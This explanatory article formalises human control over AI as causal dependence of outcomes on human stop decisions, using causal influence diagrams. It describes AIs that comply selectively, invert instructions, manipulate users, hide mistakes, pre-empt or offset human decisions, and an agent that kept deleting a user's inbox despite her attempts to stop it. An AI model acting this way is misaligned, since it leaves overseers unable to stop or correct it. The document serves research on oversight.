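# Defining human control by interventions on human decisions in causal models

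## What are structural causal models, and how do they represent a human decision?

Human control, in AI safety, usually means that people can still stop, correct or redirect an AI system once it is running. One way researchers have tried to make this idea precise is to represent the human's decision as a variable in a causal model, alongside the AI's actions and their results, and check whether changing the decision would change the outcome.

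A record of past behaviour is not enough to establish whether a human controls a system. Suppose an operator has pressed "stop" ten times and the system has halted ten times. The button may work, or the system may have finished its task each time, just as the operator, watching the progress bar, pressed the button. The two cases look the same in the log and differ only in what would have happened if the operator had decided otherwise. In this respect, control is like influence and response, which Everitt, Hammond and colleagues, writing for the Causal Incentives Working Group (researchers who apply causal models to AI safety), class as causal concepts.

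A formal answer also has a practical use. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists research programs that aim to build AI systems with a guarantee, or at least a guaranteed probability, of meeting their specification. Some of this work relies on verifiable models of how an AI affects its environment, and probabilistic causal models are one kind. Such a program can use the specification "humans remain in control" only if someone can compute whether it holds in a given model.

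The causal condition is narrower than what people usually want from oversight. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) lists four requirements for an effective overseer, drawn from earlier work: causal power, epistemic access (roughly, understanding the AI), self-control and fitting intentions. The causal condition covers only the first. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) instead bases control on setting and achieving goals, without relying on control over something else.

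### Variables, functions and contexts

A structural causal model has four parts, in the version that Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, take over from the computer scientist Judea Pearl:

- a set of endogenous variables, the ones the modeller wants to reason about;
- a set of exogenous variables, or background factors, one for each endogenous variable, standing for whatever the modeller leaves out;
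- a function for each endogenous variable, which computes its value from its direct causes (its "parents") and its own background factor, with no loops;
- a probability distribution over the background factors, which are independent of one another.

All the randomness in the model comes from the last part. A context, written ε, assigns a value to every background factor. Once the context is fixed, the functions determine the value of every other variable in turn, and Y(ε) denotes the value of Y in that context.

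The graph of a model has an arrow into each variable from each of its parents. It shows only which inputs each function may use, whereas the model also contains the functions and the probabilities (*An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). Two very different models can therefore have the same graph.

An intervention do(X=x) replaces the function for X with the constant x, leaving every other function and the distribution over background factors unchanged. The value Y takes in context ε under this intervention is the potential response $Y_{X=x}(\varepsilon)$. If X already had the value x in that context, the intervention does not change any variable's value. *Probabilities of Causation* lists this property as the consistency condition. A "soft" intervention replaces the function for X with another function instead of a constant.

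Intervening on a variable differs from observing it. In *A Decision-Based View of Causality*, Heckerman and Shachter (1994) imagine a gene that causes both lung cancer and the desire to smoke. If the gene were the only link between smoking and cancer, smokers would get cancer more often than other people, but taking up smoking would not change anyone's risk. In the model, the intervention do(smoke) removes the arrow from the gene to smoking and keeps the arrow from the gene to cancer.

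Their example of a bet shows how the calculation goes. Someone bets on a fair coin, and the person who flips it does not know the bet. Let B be the bet, C the side on which the coin lands, and W the result:

$$B = \varepsilon_B, \qquad C = \varepsilon_C, \qquad W = 1 \text{ if } B = C, \text{ otherwise } 0.$$

Take the context in which $\varepsilon_B$ is heads and $\varepsilon_C$ is tails. The bet loses, so W = 0. Under do(B=tails) the coin still lands tails, so $W_{B=\text{tails}} = 1$. The other contexts work the same way: switching the bet always switches the result. Now average over contexts:

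$$P(W_{B=\text{heads}}=1) = P(C=\text{heads}) = \tfrac12, \qquad P(W_{B=\text{tails}}=1) = P(C=\text{tails}) = \tfrac12.$$

The two interventions give the same chance of winning, even though the bet decides who wins on every flip. Anyone who compared only the probabilities would conclude that the bet makes no difference.

This is why the definition of control needs functions and contexts as well as probabilities. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox et al., 2023) reviews the three levels that Pearl distinguishes. Associational models support predictions from data, interventional models give the distribution that results from an intervention, and counterfactual models give what would have happened in a case we already know something about. We answer a counterfactual question in three steps, by updating the distribution over background factors on what we have observed, applying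 the intervention, and calculating the result. For a gambler who bet heads and lost, the first step leaves only contexts in which the coin landed tails, the second sets the bet to tails, and the third gives a probability of 1 that the gambler wins.

Not everyone accepts the third level. Dawid (2014) prefers a decision-theoretic approach without potential responses or deterministic functions, which he finds philosophically and mathematically more straightforward. Pearl holds that any probabilistic causal model can be made deterministic by adding unobserved variables, and according to *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* (2025), the dispute depends on the status of those variables. The coin poses little difficulty, because the bet doesn't affect how it lands. For a program that draws its random numbers from a seed, the seed can serve as the added variable. It is much less clear what variable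 would play this role when a person wavers between two options, which is also a problem for a definition of control that refers to single contexts.

### Decisions, utilities and policies

A structural causal model has a function for every variable, including an agent's choices, which makes it awkward for reasoning about an agent before knowing how it will behave. A causal influence diagram avoids this problem by sorting the nodes of a causal graph into three kinds. Decision nodes are variables whose values an agent chooses. Utility nodes represent what the agent is trying to maximize, and have no arrows out of them. The remaining nodes are ordinary variables, called structure nodes. An arrow from a variable into a decision node means that the agent knows that variable's value when it decides. Everitt and colleagues call these arrows information links and the variables they start from observations.

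*The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois et al., 2020) uses the example of a lecturer deciding whether to put a lecture online. The lecturer's utility is test performance, which the decision affects both directly and through attendance. The number of graduate students in the class also affects attendance. The lecturer knows this number before deciding, so the diagram has an arrow from it to the decision. Illness also reduces attendance, but nobody can know about it in advance, so there is no arrow from illness to the decision.

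The diagram is only a graph, so calculating anything requires a structural causal influence model, or SCIM (pronounced "skim"), which adds background factors, their distribution, and a function for every node except the decisions. A policy supplies the missing function, which maps the agent's observations to a decision. In the version of Everitt and colleagues, the policy may also use a private background factor, so that the agent can randomise. If M is the influence model and π the policy, the policy-completed model $M_\pi$ is M with π added to its list of functions. It is an ordinary structural causal model, in which interventions and potential responses have their usual meanings. If there are several decisions, the model is complete only once each has a function.

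Some questions, such as how likely good attendance is, have no answer until the lecturer's policy is set. But the model already determines what attendance would be in a given context if the lecture went online.

### Where the diagrams came from

Influence diagrams are older than Pearl's causal models. *Influence Diagram Retrospective* (Howard and Matheson, 2005) dates the diagrams to the mid-1970s, when they replaced the awkward manipulation of decision trees with a single picture. They were meant to help people make good decisions, and their arrows into uncertain variables recorded probabilistic dependence without implying causation. Pearl's 2005 note *Influence Diagrams—Historical and Personal Perspectives* attributes their mild influence on automated reasoning to their lack of the formal underpinnings that his Bayesian networks had from the start.

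Heckerman and Shachter brought the two lines of work together in a 1994 paper, which introduced the term "causal influence diagram" for a diagram in which no variable changes with the decisions once its parents are held fixed. They used the coin example to warn about ordinary influence diagrams, which need no arrow from the bet to the result if the coin itself is left out, because the probability of winning is one half either way. A year later, in *Decision-Theoretic Foundations for Causal Reasoning*, they called a variable responsive to a decision if in some possible state of the world it would differ between two of the available acts, and remarked that such a variable is "to some degree" under the control of the decision maker. The intervention-based definition of human control recognisably descends from that remark.

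For counterfactual questions they used a "canonical form", developed from earlier work by Howard, in which each variable downstream of a decision is a deterministic function of its own parents. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) describes this form as a decision-theoretic version of Pearl's model. Everitt and colleagues note that it permits counterfactual reasoning only downstream of decisions. If an AI reacts to a human and the AI's choice is the only decision in the diagram, the human's choice is upstream of that decision, so canonical form can't be used to answer "what would the AI have done if the human had decided otherwise?"

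The direct forerunner of the SCIM was Dawid's "functional influence diagram" of 2002, which already used functions in place of conditional probabilities. Carey and colleagues gave the model its present name and definition in 2020, making every arrow in the graph causal, and Everitt and colleagues developed it further in 2021. Hammond and colleagues then extended it to games with several agents. More recently, *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (Benthall and Lujan, 2026) lets a variable's causes restrict which decisions are available, and allows "open" root variables, for which the modeller gives neither a function nor a distribution.

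### A human, an AI and a stop decision

A small example is enough to carry most of the argument about control. An AI system is in the middle of a run. A human chooses H, where H = 1 means continue and H = 0 means stop. The AI observes H and chooses A, where A = 0 is an attempt to end the run and A = 1 keeps it going. The outcome is Y, with Y = 0 if the run ends and Y = 1 if it continues. Attempts to stop do not always succeed, so let F be a background factor that equals 1 (the stop fails) with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise. Then

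$$Y = \max(A, F).$$

If A = 1, the run continues whatever the value of F. If A = 0, the run ends, except in the one context in ten where the stop fails.

The graph is a chain, H → A → Y. The arrow from H to A is an information link: the AI can take the human's decision into account, but the graph doesn't require it to. There is no arrow from H to Y, so the human can't shut the AI down directly, and the human's decision can affect the outcome only through the AI.

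The model does not yet specify a function for A. Suppose the AI's policy is to do what the human decides, so A = H. The outcome is then Y = max(H, F). Under do(H=1), the potential response is $Y_{H=1} = 1$, so the run continues in every context. Under do(H=0), it is $Y_{H=0} = F$, so the run ends with probability 0.9. The opposite policy, A = 1 − H, fits the same diagram, but under it the run always continues when the human decides to stop it.

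The example is a simplified variant of the "shutdown problem" in *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023), which has a chain of five nodes: an early decision by the AI, the human's request, a second decision by the AI, the shutdown event, and the human's utility. The early decision is included because an AI may influence the request before the human makes it. Carey and Everitt separate the AI's second decision from the shutdown event, as A is separate from Y here, to represent an AI that tries to shut down but cannot, perhaps because it has created other agents that carry on. This separation also allows the model to include a human who overrides the AI by cutting the power, which would add an arrow from H to Y in the small example.

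H can be either a decision node or an ordinary variable with a fixed rule. Hammond and colleagues allow several agents in one graph, each with its own decisions and utilities. In one of their examples, a worker decides whether to go to university, and an automated hiring system observes the worker's education and decides whether to offer a job. When H is a decision node, the human has a policy too, and one can ask which policy would serve the human best. Carey and Everitt instead treat H as an ordinary variable, since they are interested in the AI's decision problem. This lets them allow for any human behaviour, whereas an earlier model of an AI with an off switch assumed a more or less rational human.

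Intervening on H has the same effect whether an agent chose the rule that produces H or the modeller wrote it down. If the operator stops one run in five at random and the AI does as the operator decides, runs end with probability 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. A different operator or policy would give a different probability. But do(H=0) discards the rule that produced H, so changing that rule does not change $Y_{H=0}$ in any context, as long as the AI's policy and the rest of the model stay fixed.

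The intervention must change H and affect nothing else directly. Heckerman and Shachter made this point against Pearl, who took the notion of an intervention as given. Suppose we test whether wealth makes people happy by giving someone a large sum of stolen money and telling them where it came from. For most people this would be a poor test, because knowing the source affects their happiness directly as well as through their wealth. So we already need some causal knowledge to recognise a clean intervention. A human stop decision raises the same problem. An engineer could bring about H = 0 by sounding an alarm that frightens the operator into pressing the button. But if the AI has a microphone, the alarm may also change A by a path that does not pass through H, and the engineer would then wrongly attribute that effect to the human's decision.

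## What does it mean for an outcome to depend on a human decision?

Once every agent's policy is in place, a context settles both what happens and what would have happened under any intervention. The human controls the outcome Y through the decision H in context ε if

$$Y_{H=h}(\varepsilon) \neq Y(\varepsilon) \quad \text{for some value } h.$$

An outcome depends on a human decision if some other decision would have changed the actual outcome. This is called counterfactual dependence. *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Beckers, 2025) follows Halpern in defining it the same way for any two variables. Everitt and colleagues use the same condition, with the AI's decision in place of the outcome, to define when an AI's policy responds to a variable.

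Which decision the human actually made doesn't affect whether the outcome depends on H, even though the definition mentions the actual outcome. If every value of H leads to the same outcome, no intervention on H can change it. If two values lead to different outcomes, at least one of those outcomes differs from the actual one. So for the stop decision, we only need to compare $Y_{H=0}(\varepsilon)$ with $Y_{H=1}(\varepsilon)$.

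The comparison requires the model's functions as well as its graph. Beckers proves that if Y depends on X, there must be a path of arrows from X to Y, but a path does not guarantee dependence. Suppose Z determines only the sign of X, and Y is the absolute value of X. A path runs from Z through X to Y, yet changing Z never changes Y.

Philosophers have long linked causation to control. In the manipulability theories surveyed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*, a cause is a means of manipulating its effect. Beckers describes a cause, on this view, as a tool that gives "a certain amount of control" over its effect in some situation. A definition of human control must specify both the amount of control and the situation more precisely.

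### Some contexts, every context, or the average

The inequality above concerns a single context. It extends to a whole model in at least three ways, counting only contexts that have some probability of occurring:

- Dependence in some context: there is a context ε and a value h with $Y_{H=h}(\varepsilon) \neq Y(\varepsilon)$.
- Dependence in every context: for each context ε there is such a value h, which may differ from context to context.
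- Dependence on average: $P(Y=0 \mid do(H=0)) \neq P(Y=0 \mid do(H=1))$. The difference between the two probabilities is the average effect of deciding to stop.

If an outcome only has to depend on the human's decision in some context, an AI that nearly always ignores the human can meet the condition. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies a hazard analysis method from safety engineering to AI. One of its scenarios is an AI with its own goals that complies with control actions only when they support those goals or at least don't interfere with them. The human's decision makes a difference when it doesn't conflict with the AI's goals, so this AI meets the condition. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) discusses a stronger notion, the "control variable", which is a parameter whose changes lead to systematic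 changes in other variables, though the paper applies it to an AI's control over its own actions.

The average effect has a different weakness because common contexts dominate it. If the AI's goals conflict with the human's command in one run in a thousand, the average effect can be close to its maximum, even though the human may most need to intervene in that run.

Dependence in every context rules out this kind of selective compliance, but it is so strict that an obedient AI can fail it. In the running example, where 0 stands for stopping and F = 1 means that the stop fails, the "obey" policy (A = H) gives $Y_{H=1} = 1$ and $Y_{H=0} = F$. When F = 0, the run continues under one decision and ends under the other. When F = 1, it continues either way, so in 10 per cent of contexts the human's decision changes nothing. Averaging over contexts,

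$$P(Y=0 \mid do(H=0)) = 0.9, \qquad P(Y=0 \mid do(H=1)) = 0,$$

and the average effect is 0.9. The AI does everything the human asks, and the shortfall comes entirely from the stop mechanism.

Dependence in every context doesn't imply dependence on average either. The bet on a coin decided who won on every flip, but betting heads and betting tails had the same chance of winning. Statisticians make the same distinction when they analyze experiments. Neyman proposed testing whether a treatment has zero effect on average, and Fisher proposed testing whether it has zero effect on each individual. Ding (2014) points out in *A Paradox From Randomization-Based Causal Inference* that Fisher's hypothesis implies Neyman's. If we replace individuals with contexts, a non-zero average effect proves that H matters in some context, but a zero average effect proves very little. Ding also found that the results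 of statistical tests don't always fit this implication, since in many realistic experiments the tests reject Neyman's hypothesis but not Fisher's.

### Dependence and obedience

None of these conditions refers to what the human's decision means. Suppose the AI's policy is "invert", A = 1 − H. Then Y = max(1 − H, F), so $Y_{H=0} = 1$ and $Y_{H=1} = F$. The run always continues when the human decides to stop it, and ends with probability 0.9 when the human decides to let it continue. The average effect of deciding to stop on the probability that the run ends is 0 − 0.9 = −0.9, the same size as before with the opposite sign. The outcome depends on H in the same contexts as under "obey", even though the AI disobeys every instruction.

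An AI could also toss a private coin in each run, obeying the human's decision on heads and inverting it on tails. The coin is then part of the context, and the three policies compare as follows.

| AI's policy | Chance the run ends under do(H=0) | Chance the run ends under do(H=1) | Average effect of "stop" | Share of contexts where H matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obey | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 90% |
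| Invert | 0 | 0.9 | −0.9 | 90% |
| Toss a coin | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0 | 90% |

The policies have the same value in the last column because it counts a context whichever way the outcome responds. Let $p_+$ be the probability of a context in which the run would end under "stop" and continue under "continue", and $p_-$ the probability of a context in which the reverse holds. Then H matters with probability $p_+ + p_-$, while the average effect is $p_+ - p_-$. Under the coin-tossing policy both probabilities are 0.45, so the average effect is 0.

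*Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (2025) calls $p_+$ the probability of necessity and sufficiency. *Causes of Effects* (2021) also defines two related probabilities that take into account what has already happened. The probability of necessity applies when the human decided to stop and the run ended. It is the probability that the run would otherwise have continued, and under "obey" it is 1. The probability of sufficiency applies when the human let the run continue and it did. It is the probability that a stop would have ended the run, and under "obey" it is 0.9. The probability of necessity is higher because a run that ended on request is evidence that the stop worked that time. An accident investigator will usually want the probability of necessity, but an operator wondering whether the button would work right now needs the probability of sufficiency.

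Obedience is a separate condition. Carey and Everitt define it as shutdown with probability one under an intervention that sets the human's request to "stop", which in the notation used here is

$$P(Y=0 \mid do(H=0)) = 1.$$

The "obey" policy falls short, at 0.9, because the condition is about whether the shutdown happens, not whether the AI attempts it. Obedience also doesn't restrict what happens under do(H=1). If the stop mechanism never failed, an AI that ended every run would count as obedient even though the human's decision changed nothing. Obedience implies dependence only if the run would sometimes continue when the human decides to continue.

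A system can disobey a human and still produce a good result. Carey and Everitt's main example is a chatbot trained to keep a user talking. Under one policy they consider, the chatbot manipulates the user and then does the opposite of what the user asks. It still shuts down when it should, because it has worked out what the user values. Someone who looked only at the results might be satisfied, even though the user's instructions have the opposite of their intended effect.

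### Changing the outcome and choosing it

Counterfactual dependence guarantees that some other decision would have changed the outcome. People who want control usually also want some decision to be available that brings about each outcome they might reasonably prefer. When Y has only two values, the two conditions are equivalent within a context, since a decision that changes the outcome must produce the other value. With three values, the first condition can hold without the second. Suppose an operator can tell an AI to continue, pause, or undo its work, and the AI treats "undo" as "pause". The outcome depends on the operator's decision in every context, but the operator cannot get the work undone.

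Philosophers of biology discuss a similar distinction under the name "causal specificity". Weber's *Coherent Causal Control* explains it as the difference between a cause that supports fine-grained control and one that only acts like a switch. A switch is enough for an emergency stop, but an operator who is supposed to redirect an AI needs finer control.

Some outcomes may also be easier to bring about than others. *Designing Accountable Systems* (2021) includes a model of a self-driving car that brakes if either the driving system or the human safety driver commands it to. The driver can make the car brake in any context, but can't prevent it from braking when the driving system commands it. The designers may have intended this difference, and a single figure for the driver's control would not show it.

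People must also decide without knowing the context. In a lottery, every draw has a winning number, so in every context whether the buyer wins depends on the number they choose. But nobody would say that the buyer controls whether they win, because the winning value of h varies with the context and no single value wins in most contexts. For this reason, *Reframing AI Loss of Control* requires that whoever is in control can achieve their goals reliably, which excludes winning the lottery without cheating. It also requires that the goal not be inevitable, so humanity does not control the sunrise, even though the sun will rise tomorrow for anyone who wants it to.

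In the causal model, reliability requires that for each outcome y the human might want, some decision h makes $P(Y=y \mid do(H=h))$ high. Under "obey", the human can make the run continue with probability 1 or end with probability 0.9. "Invert" gives the same probabilities with the decisions swapped, so a human who knows that the AI inverts instructions can steer it as well as an obedient one, by pressing "continue" to stop it. Under the coin-tossing policy, the human can end the run with probability at most 0.45, and knowing the policy doesn't help unless the human can also see the coin.

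### Why the test uses an intervention

The operator who watches a progress bar shows how far a log of past runs can differ from the result of an intervention. Let T equal 1 when the AI has finished its task and 0 otherwise, each with probability one half. The operator decides to stop exactly when the task is finished, so H = 1 − T. The AI ignores the operator and tries to end the run when the task is finished, so A = 1 − T. In the record of past runs,

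$$P(Y=0 \mid H=0) = 0.9, \qquad P(Y=0 \mid H=1) = 0.$$

These are the same figures as for the "obey" policy. But an intervention on H leaves T alone, and the AI goes by T:

$$P(Y=0 \mid do(H=0)) = P(Y=0 \mid do(H=1)) = 0.5 \times 0.9 = 0.45.$$

The average effect is zero, and the decision doesn't matter in any context. Carey and Everitt call a policy obedient "on distribution" if the system never keeps running after a stop request that actually occurs. The AI that follows the progress bar would meet this weaker condition if the stop mechanism never failed, but it would still continue half of its runs under do(H=0).

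A record also contains no information about decisions that nobody has made. If no operator has ever pressed the emergency stop, the probability that the run ends given H = 0 is undefined, but the model still defines the probability under do(H=0).

An operator's choice can be free without being an intervention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a barometer. Falling air pressure moves the needle and brings storms, but the needle has no effect on the weather. If an experimenter freely decides to set the needle to match the air pressure, the needle will still predict storms. The operator with the progress bar is in the same position, because their choice, however free, shares a cause with the outcome.

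The intervention do(H=h) removes every arrow into H, including the one from T. This separates the effect of the decision from the effects of its causes, but it also means that the test result does not depend on how the human came to decide. Suppose an AI hides its mistakes so that the operator sees no reason to stop it, but would obey if the operator did decide to stop it. The average effect is 0.9, the same as for an AI with a well-informed operator. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues hold that a choice can have causes and be predictable and still count as a decision, as long as there is some sense in which it could go either way.

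### Changing the human's decision rule

Fixing H at a single value is a crude way to represent an operator who responds to what is happening. Suppose one run in five goes wrong (W = 1), and the operator sees W before deciding and wants to end only the runs that are going wrong. Stops fail one time in ten, independently of W, and the AI obeys. Under do(H=1) every run continues, so the result is right with probability 0.8. Under do(H=0) the result is right when a bad run ends or when the stop fails on a good one, which has probability 0.18 + 0.08 = 0.26. If we instead replace the operator's function with the rule "stop if W = 1, otherwise continue", every good run continues and nine in ten bad runs end, so the result is right with probability 0.8 + 0.18 = 0.98. If the AI inverted instructions, the same rule would give the right result with probability 0.08.

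This is a soft intervention, and it keeps the arrow from W to H. Within a single context, it adds nothing to the basic test, because the rule produces only one decision there. If some rule would change the outcome, so would fixing H to the decision that rule produces. Rules matter when the question covers many contexts and the human can tell some of them apart.

Hammond and colleagues represent decision rules explicitly in what they call a mechanised game. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) describes how each decision in such a game gets an extra parent, whose value is the rule the agent uses. Intervening on H changes the human's decision, while intervening on H's extra parent changes the rule the human uses to make it. Because agents may choose their rules based on other agents' rules, intervening on the human's rule can also change the AI's policy.

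Carey and Everitt use rule interventions to ask what would happen if the human changed their mind. A user who comes to like a chatbot will ask it to shut down in fewer situations, rather than switch to one fixed answer. They therefore replace the functions for both the human's request and the human's utility. They call a policy non-obstructive for a given set of such changes if, after each change, the human's expected utility is at least as high as if the system had shut down. The chatbot that manipulates and then inverts fails this test. If the user comes to want only to be obeyed, and still makes requests by the same rule, the user's expected utility is −1, compared with 0 if the chatbot had shut down.

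## How can an AI's policy make a human decision causally idle?

In the running example, the graph H → A → Y has a path from the human's stop decision to the outcome. Suppose the AI's policy is A = 1 whatever the human decides. The graph is the same for every policy, so the path is still there, but the outcome is now Y = max(1, F) = 1. The run therefore continues in every context, even if the human presses the stop button.

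A decision like this is causally idle. Formally, H is idle for Y under the policy π if, in the policy-completed model $M_\pi$,

$$Y_{H=h}(\varepsilon) = Y(\varepsilon) \quad \text{for every value } h \text{ and every context } \varepsilon \text{ that can occur.}$$

Causal idleness is the negation of "dependence in some context". Everitt and colleagues use much the same relation in their proofs and call it "causal irrelevance". The definition has to include the policy because a decision can be idle under one policy and effective under another.

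Idleness is a stronger condition than having no effect on average. *Teaching Transformers Causal Reasoning through Axiomatic Training* (2024) restates a weaker, probabilistic notion from Galles and Pearl, in which X is irrelevant to Y if every intervention on X gives Y the same probabilities. The human's decision meets this condition with the coin-tossing AI, but only because the coin is exactly fair. If the AI obeys 60 per cent of the time, the two probabilities become 0.54 and 0.36. Galles and Pearl call an irrelevance stable if it holds under every such change in the probabilities. The irrelevance of an idle decision is always stable, because the decision has no effect in any context.

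In the chain H → A → Y, the human's decision is idle whenever the AI's policy doesn't respond to it. The decision can also be idle when the policy does respond. For example, an AI might react to every "stop" by moving the run to another server, so the decision changes what the AI does but the run continues.

### Ignoring the decision, or predicting it

The constant policy A = 1 is the simplest way to make a human decision idle, and something like it happens in practice. Fortune (2026) reported that Summer Yue, a director of AI safety research at Meta, told an autonomous agent called OpenClaw to confirm before acting, but it began deleting her inbox. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer hosting it. According to OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), she tried repeatedly to stop it remotely, and it deleted hundreds of emails.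 A causal model of the episode needs two human decisions, because her messages from the phone had no effect but her intervention at the computer did.

*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue kept by the AI evaluation organisation METR, lists 44 cases in which agents took steps clearly against the user's intention, 25 of them with elements of both overreach and deception. A study by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, summarised in OECD's *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026), found nearly 700 cases of AI systems ignoring instructions, evading safeguards or deceiving users. These collections show that agents sometimes disregard people, but they don't show how often, because nobody counted the runs in which the agent complied. Each case also comes from a single context, and an agent that ignored one instruction may well obey the next, so the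 user's decisions need not be causally idle in general.

An AI can also make a decision idle while almost always doing what the human decides. Suppose the operator has habits: some kinds of run they usually stop, and others they usually let continue. Let K be the habitual decision for a given run, 0 or 1 with probability one half each. The operator follows the habit in 95 per cent of runs. The AI knows the habits and sets A = K without waiting for H, so its forecast of the operator's decision is right 95 per cent of the time. In the record of past runs,

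$$P(Y=0 \mid H=0) = 0.95 \times 0.9 = 0.855, \qquad P(Y=0 \mid H=1) = 0.05 \times 0.9 = 0.045.$$

As with the AI that followed the progress bar, intervening on H doesn't change what the AI goes by:

$$P(Y=0 \mid do(H=0)) = P(Y=0 \mid do(H=1)) = 0.5 \times 0.9 = 0.45.$$

The decision is idle in every context because Y = max(K, F) doesn't contain H. The operator would have trouble noticing this. They get the outcome they decided on in 90.5 per cent of runs, compared with 95 per cent under an AI that obeys, and some failures are normal because the stop mechanism is unreliable. The two policies produce different outcomes only when the operator departs from habit, which is also when a stop button is most likely to be needed.

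Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, ask whether humans still have true causal agency if AI systems pre-empt most of their actions. They propose testing how well an AI can predict a person's future choices, and suggest that above some level of accuracy (they mention 30 per cent) it could be said to pre-empt the person's agency. On the causal definition, the test should measure whether the AI's action depends on the human's decision, not how accurately the AI predicts it. An AI that forecasts the decision with 99 per cent accuracy and prepares for it, but waits for H before acting, leaves the human's average effect at 0.9. An AI that forecasts barely better than chance still makes the decision idle if it acts on its forecast without waiting.

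### Compensating for the decision

In the prediction example the decision and the outcome are correlated although neither affects the other. The opposite can happen too. Suppose a human allots H units of some resource to a project, where H is between 0 and 10. The AI sees the allotment and adds A = 10 − H units of its own. The total is

$$Y = H + A = H + (10 - H) = 10.$$

The human's decision is idle because it doesn't change the total, even though the human's units are part of that total. For example, the human allots 4 units and the AI adds 6, for a total of 10. If the human had allotted 7, the AI would have added 3, and the total would still have been 10. If the AI's contribution were held at 6 instead, raising the human's allotment to 7 would raise the total to 13. The change therefore has a direct effect of +3 and an indirect effect of −3 through the AI, so its total effect is zero.

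Everitt and colleagues write such quantities as nested counterfactuals, in which one variable takes the value it would have had under a different intervention. The direct effect compares the actual total of 10 with $Y_{H=7,\,A=A_{H=4}}$, the total if the human allots 7 but the AI adds what it would have added to an allotment of 4. The indirect effect compares the actual total with $Y_{H=4,\,A=A_{H=7}}$, the total if the human allots 4 but the AI adds the 3 it would have added to an allotment of 7, which is 4 + 3 = 7. The direct effect measures what the human could do if the AI didn't react, but the AI does react, so this effect shouldn't count as control over the total.

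Compensation makes it hard to infer causes from data. Many methods of causal inference assume "faithfulness", which Kennaway (2015), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, sums up as "no causation without correlation". A control system, such as a thermostat or a car's cruise control, can violate this assumption because it is built to hold one variable near a set value by opposing whatever would push it away. Faithfulness is usually defended on the grounds that two causal routes would have zero probability of cancelling exactly if the numbers in the model came from a reasonable probability distribution, but this doesn't account for systems designed to cancel.

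Kennaway simulated a simple controller that holds a variable P at zero while a random disturbance D pushes on it. The controller's output O adds to the disturbance, so P = O + D, and O keeps changing for as long as P is off target. Although both O and D directly cause P, their correlations with it were 0.002 and 0.043, which are indistinguishable from zero. The correlation between O and D was −0.999, even though the controller has no sensor for D and reacts only to P. Neither collecting more data nor changing the controller's settings slightly would remove the pattern. In the allotment example, the human's decision plays the part of the disturbance and the AI's contribution plays the part of the output. (Kennaway's systems contain a feedback loop, which the causal models used here don't allow. The equation A = 10 − H describes the result once such a loop has settled.)

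Kennaway describes a way to find a hidden controller, called the "Test for the Controlled Variable". An experimenter varies something that ought to affect P through a visible physical mechanism. If P barely moves, something must be opposing the change, and the experimenter then looks for a variable that moves the other way. The disturbance must be small and slow enough for the controller to handle. For the same reason, the human's decision stops being idle when the AI cannot offset it. If the human could allot 12 units and the AI could not remove any, the total would rise to 12. Backup mechanisms also keep an outcome constant, but they act only when something else fails.

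### Acting first, and narrowing the options

An AI that acts before the human decides can't respond to the decision, and may settle the outcome all the same. Let A = 1 mean that the AI deletes some files at once, and A = 0 that it waits. The human then chooses H = 1 (delete) or H = 0 (keep). The files are gone (Y = 1) if either of them deletes:

$$Y = \max(A, H).$$

If the AI waits, Y = H, so the human's decision determines Y. If the AI acts at once, Y = 1 whatever the human decides, so the decision is idle. The model has no arrow from H to A, so the AI's policy doesn't respond to H in either case. Checking whether an AI responds to human decisions would therefore miss this form of idleness.

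Yue told the agent to confirm before acting, so that the human decision would come before the action. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, draws the lesson that an instruction in ordinary language isn't necessarily an enforced boundary. In a causal model, an enforced permission check puts H into the function for Y, where the AI's policy can't remove it, whereas an instruction to the agent works only if the policy responds to it. The case also shows that one decision can be idle for some outcomes and effective for others, since reaching the computer saved the remaining emails but not the ones already gone.

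The last mechanism is restricting the options the human sees. Suppose ten airlines fly a route, and an assistant shows its user three flights, all with the same airline. The user's choice determines the departure time but not which airline gets the money. Whether the choice counts as idle with respect to the airline depends on which values of H the test includes. It is idle if the test includes only the three flights shown. If the test includes every flight on the route, the choice isn't idle, but only because of options the user never sees. Anyone who applies the definition therefore has to specify which options are really available.

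Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, argues that AI systems shape consequential decisions before anyone chooses, by ranking career paths or turning merit and need into scores, so people can have plenty of options and still lack a meaningful choice. Ji supports the argument with philosophy and a few cases, but doesn't measure how often this happens.

A person's choices can also narrow while the available options stay the same. Mitelut and colleagues simulated simple learning agents that receive recommendations from truthful, non-coercive AI systems. Small random biases could grow, and the AI could change the simulated human's values drastically even when its influence was ten to a hundred times weaker than other influences. But a person who always picks the same option on an AI's advice still has causal control, because picking another would have changed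 the outcome. The definition of idleness doesn't cover this kind of loss, or an AI that hides its mistakes from the operator.

*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) models a partial case, in which a person's decisions keep some effect, but less of the kind they would care about. It compares what the person could have attained with no AI adviser with what they can expect to attain after relying on one. Under the paper's assumptions, the best result they can secure by their own choices gets worse as the relationship goes on, although what they want stays the same. This result is theoretical, and nobody has yet tested it on real users.

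### Human decisions in the supervision of agents

Much of the evidence about AI agents concerns a problem that resembles causal idleness but is different from it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97 per cent of its permission prompts, which ask them to approve individual actions. Most of these actions are probably safe, so Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, in which one prompt per session showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked 13.6 per cent of these commands, and the rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

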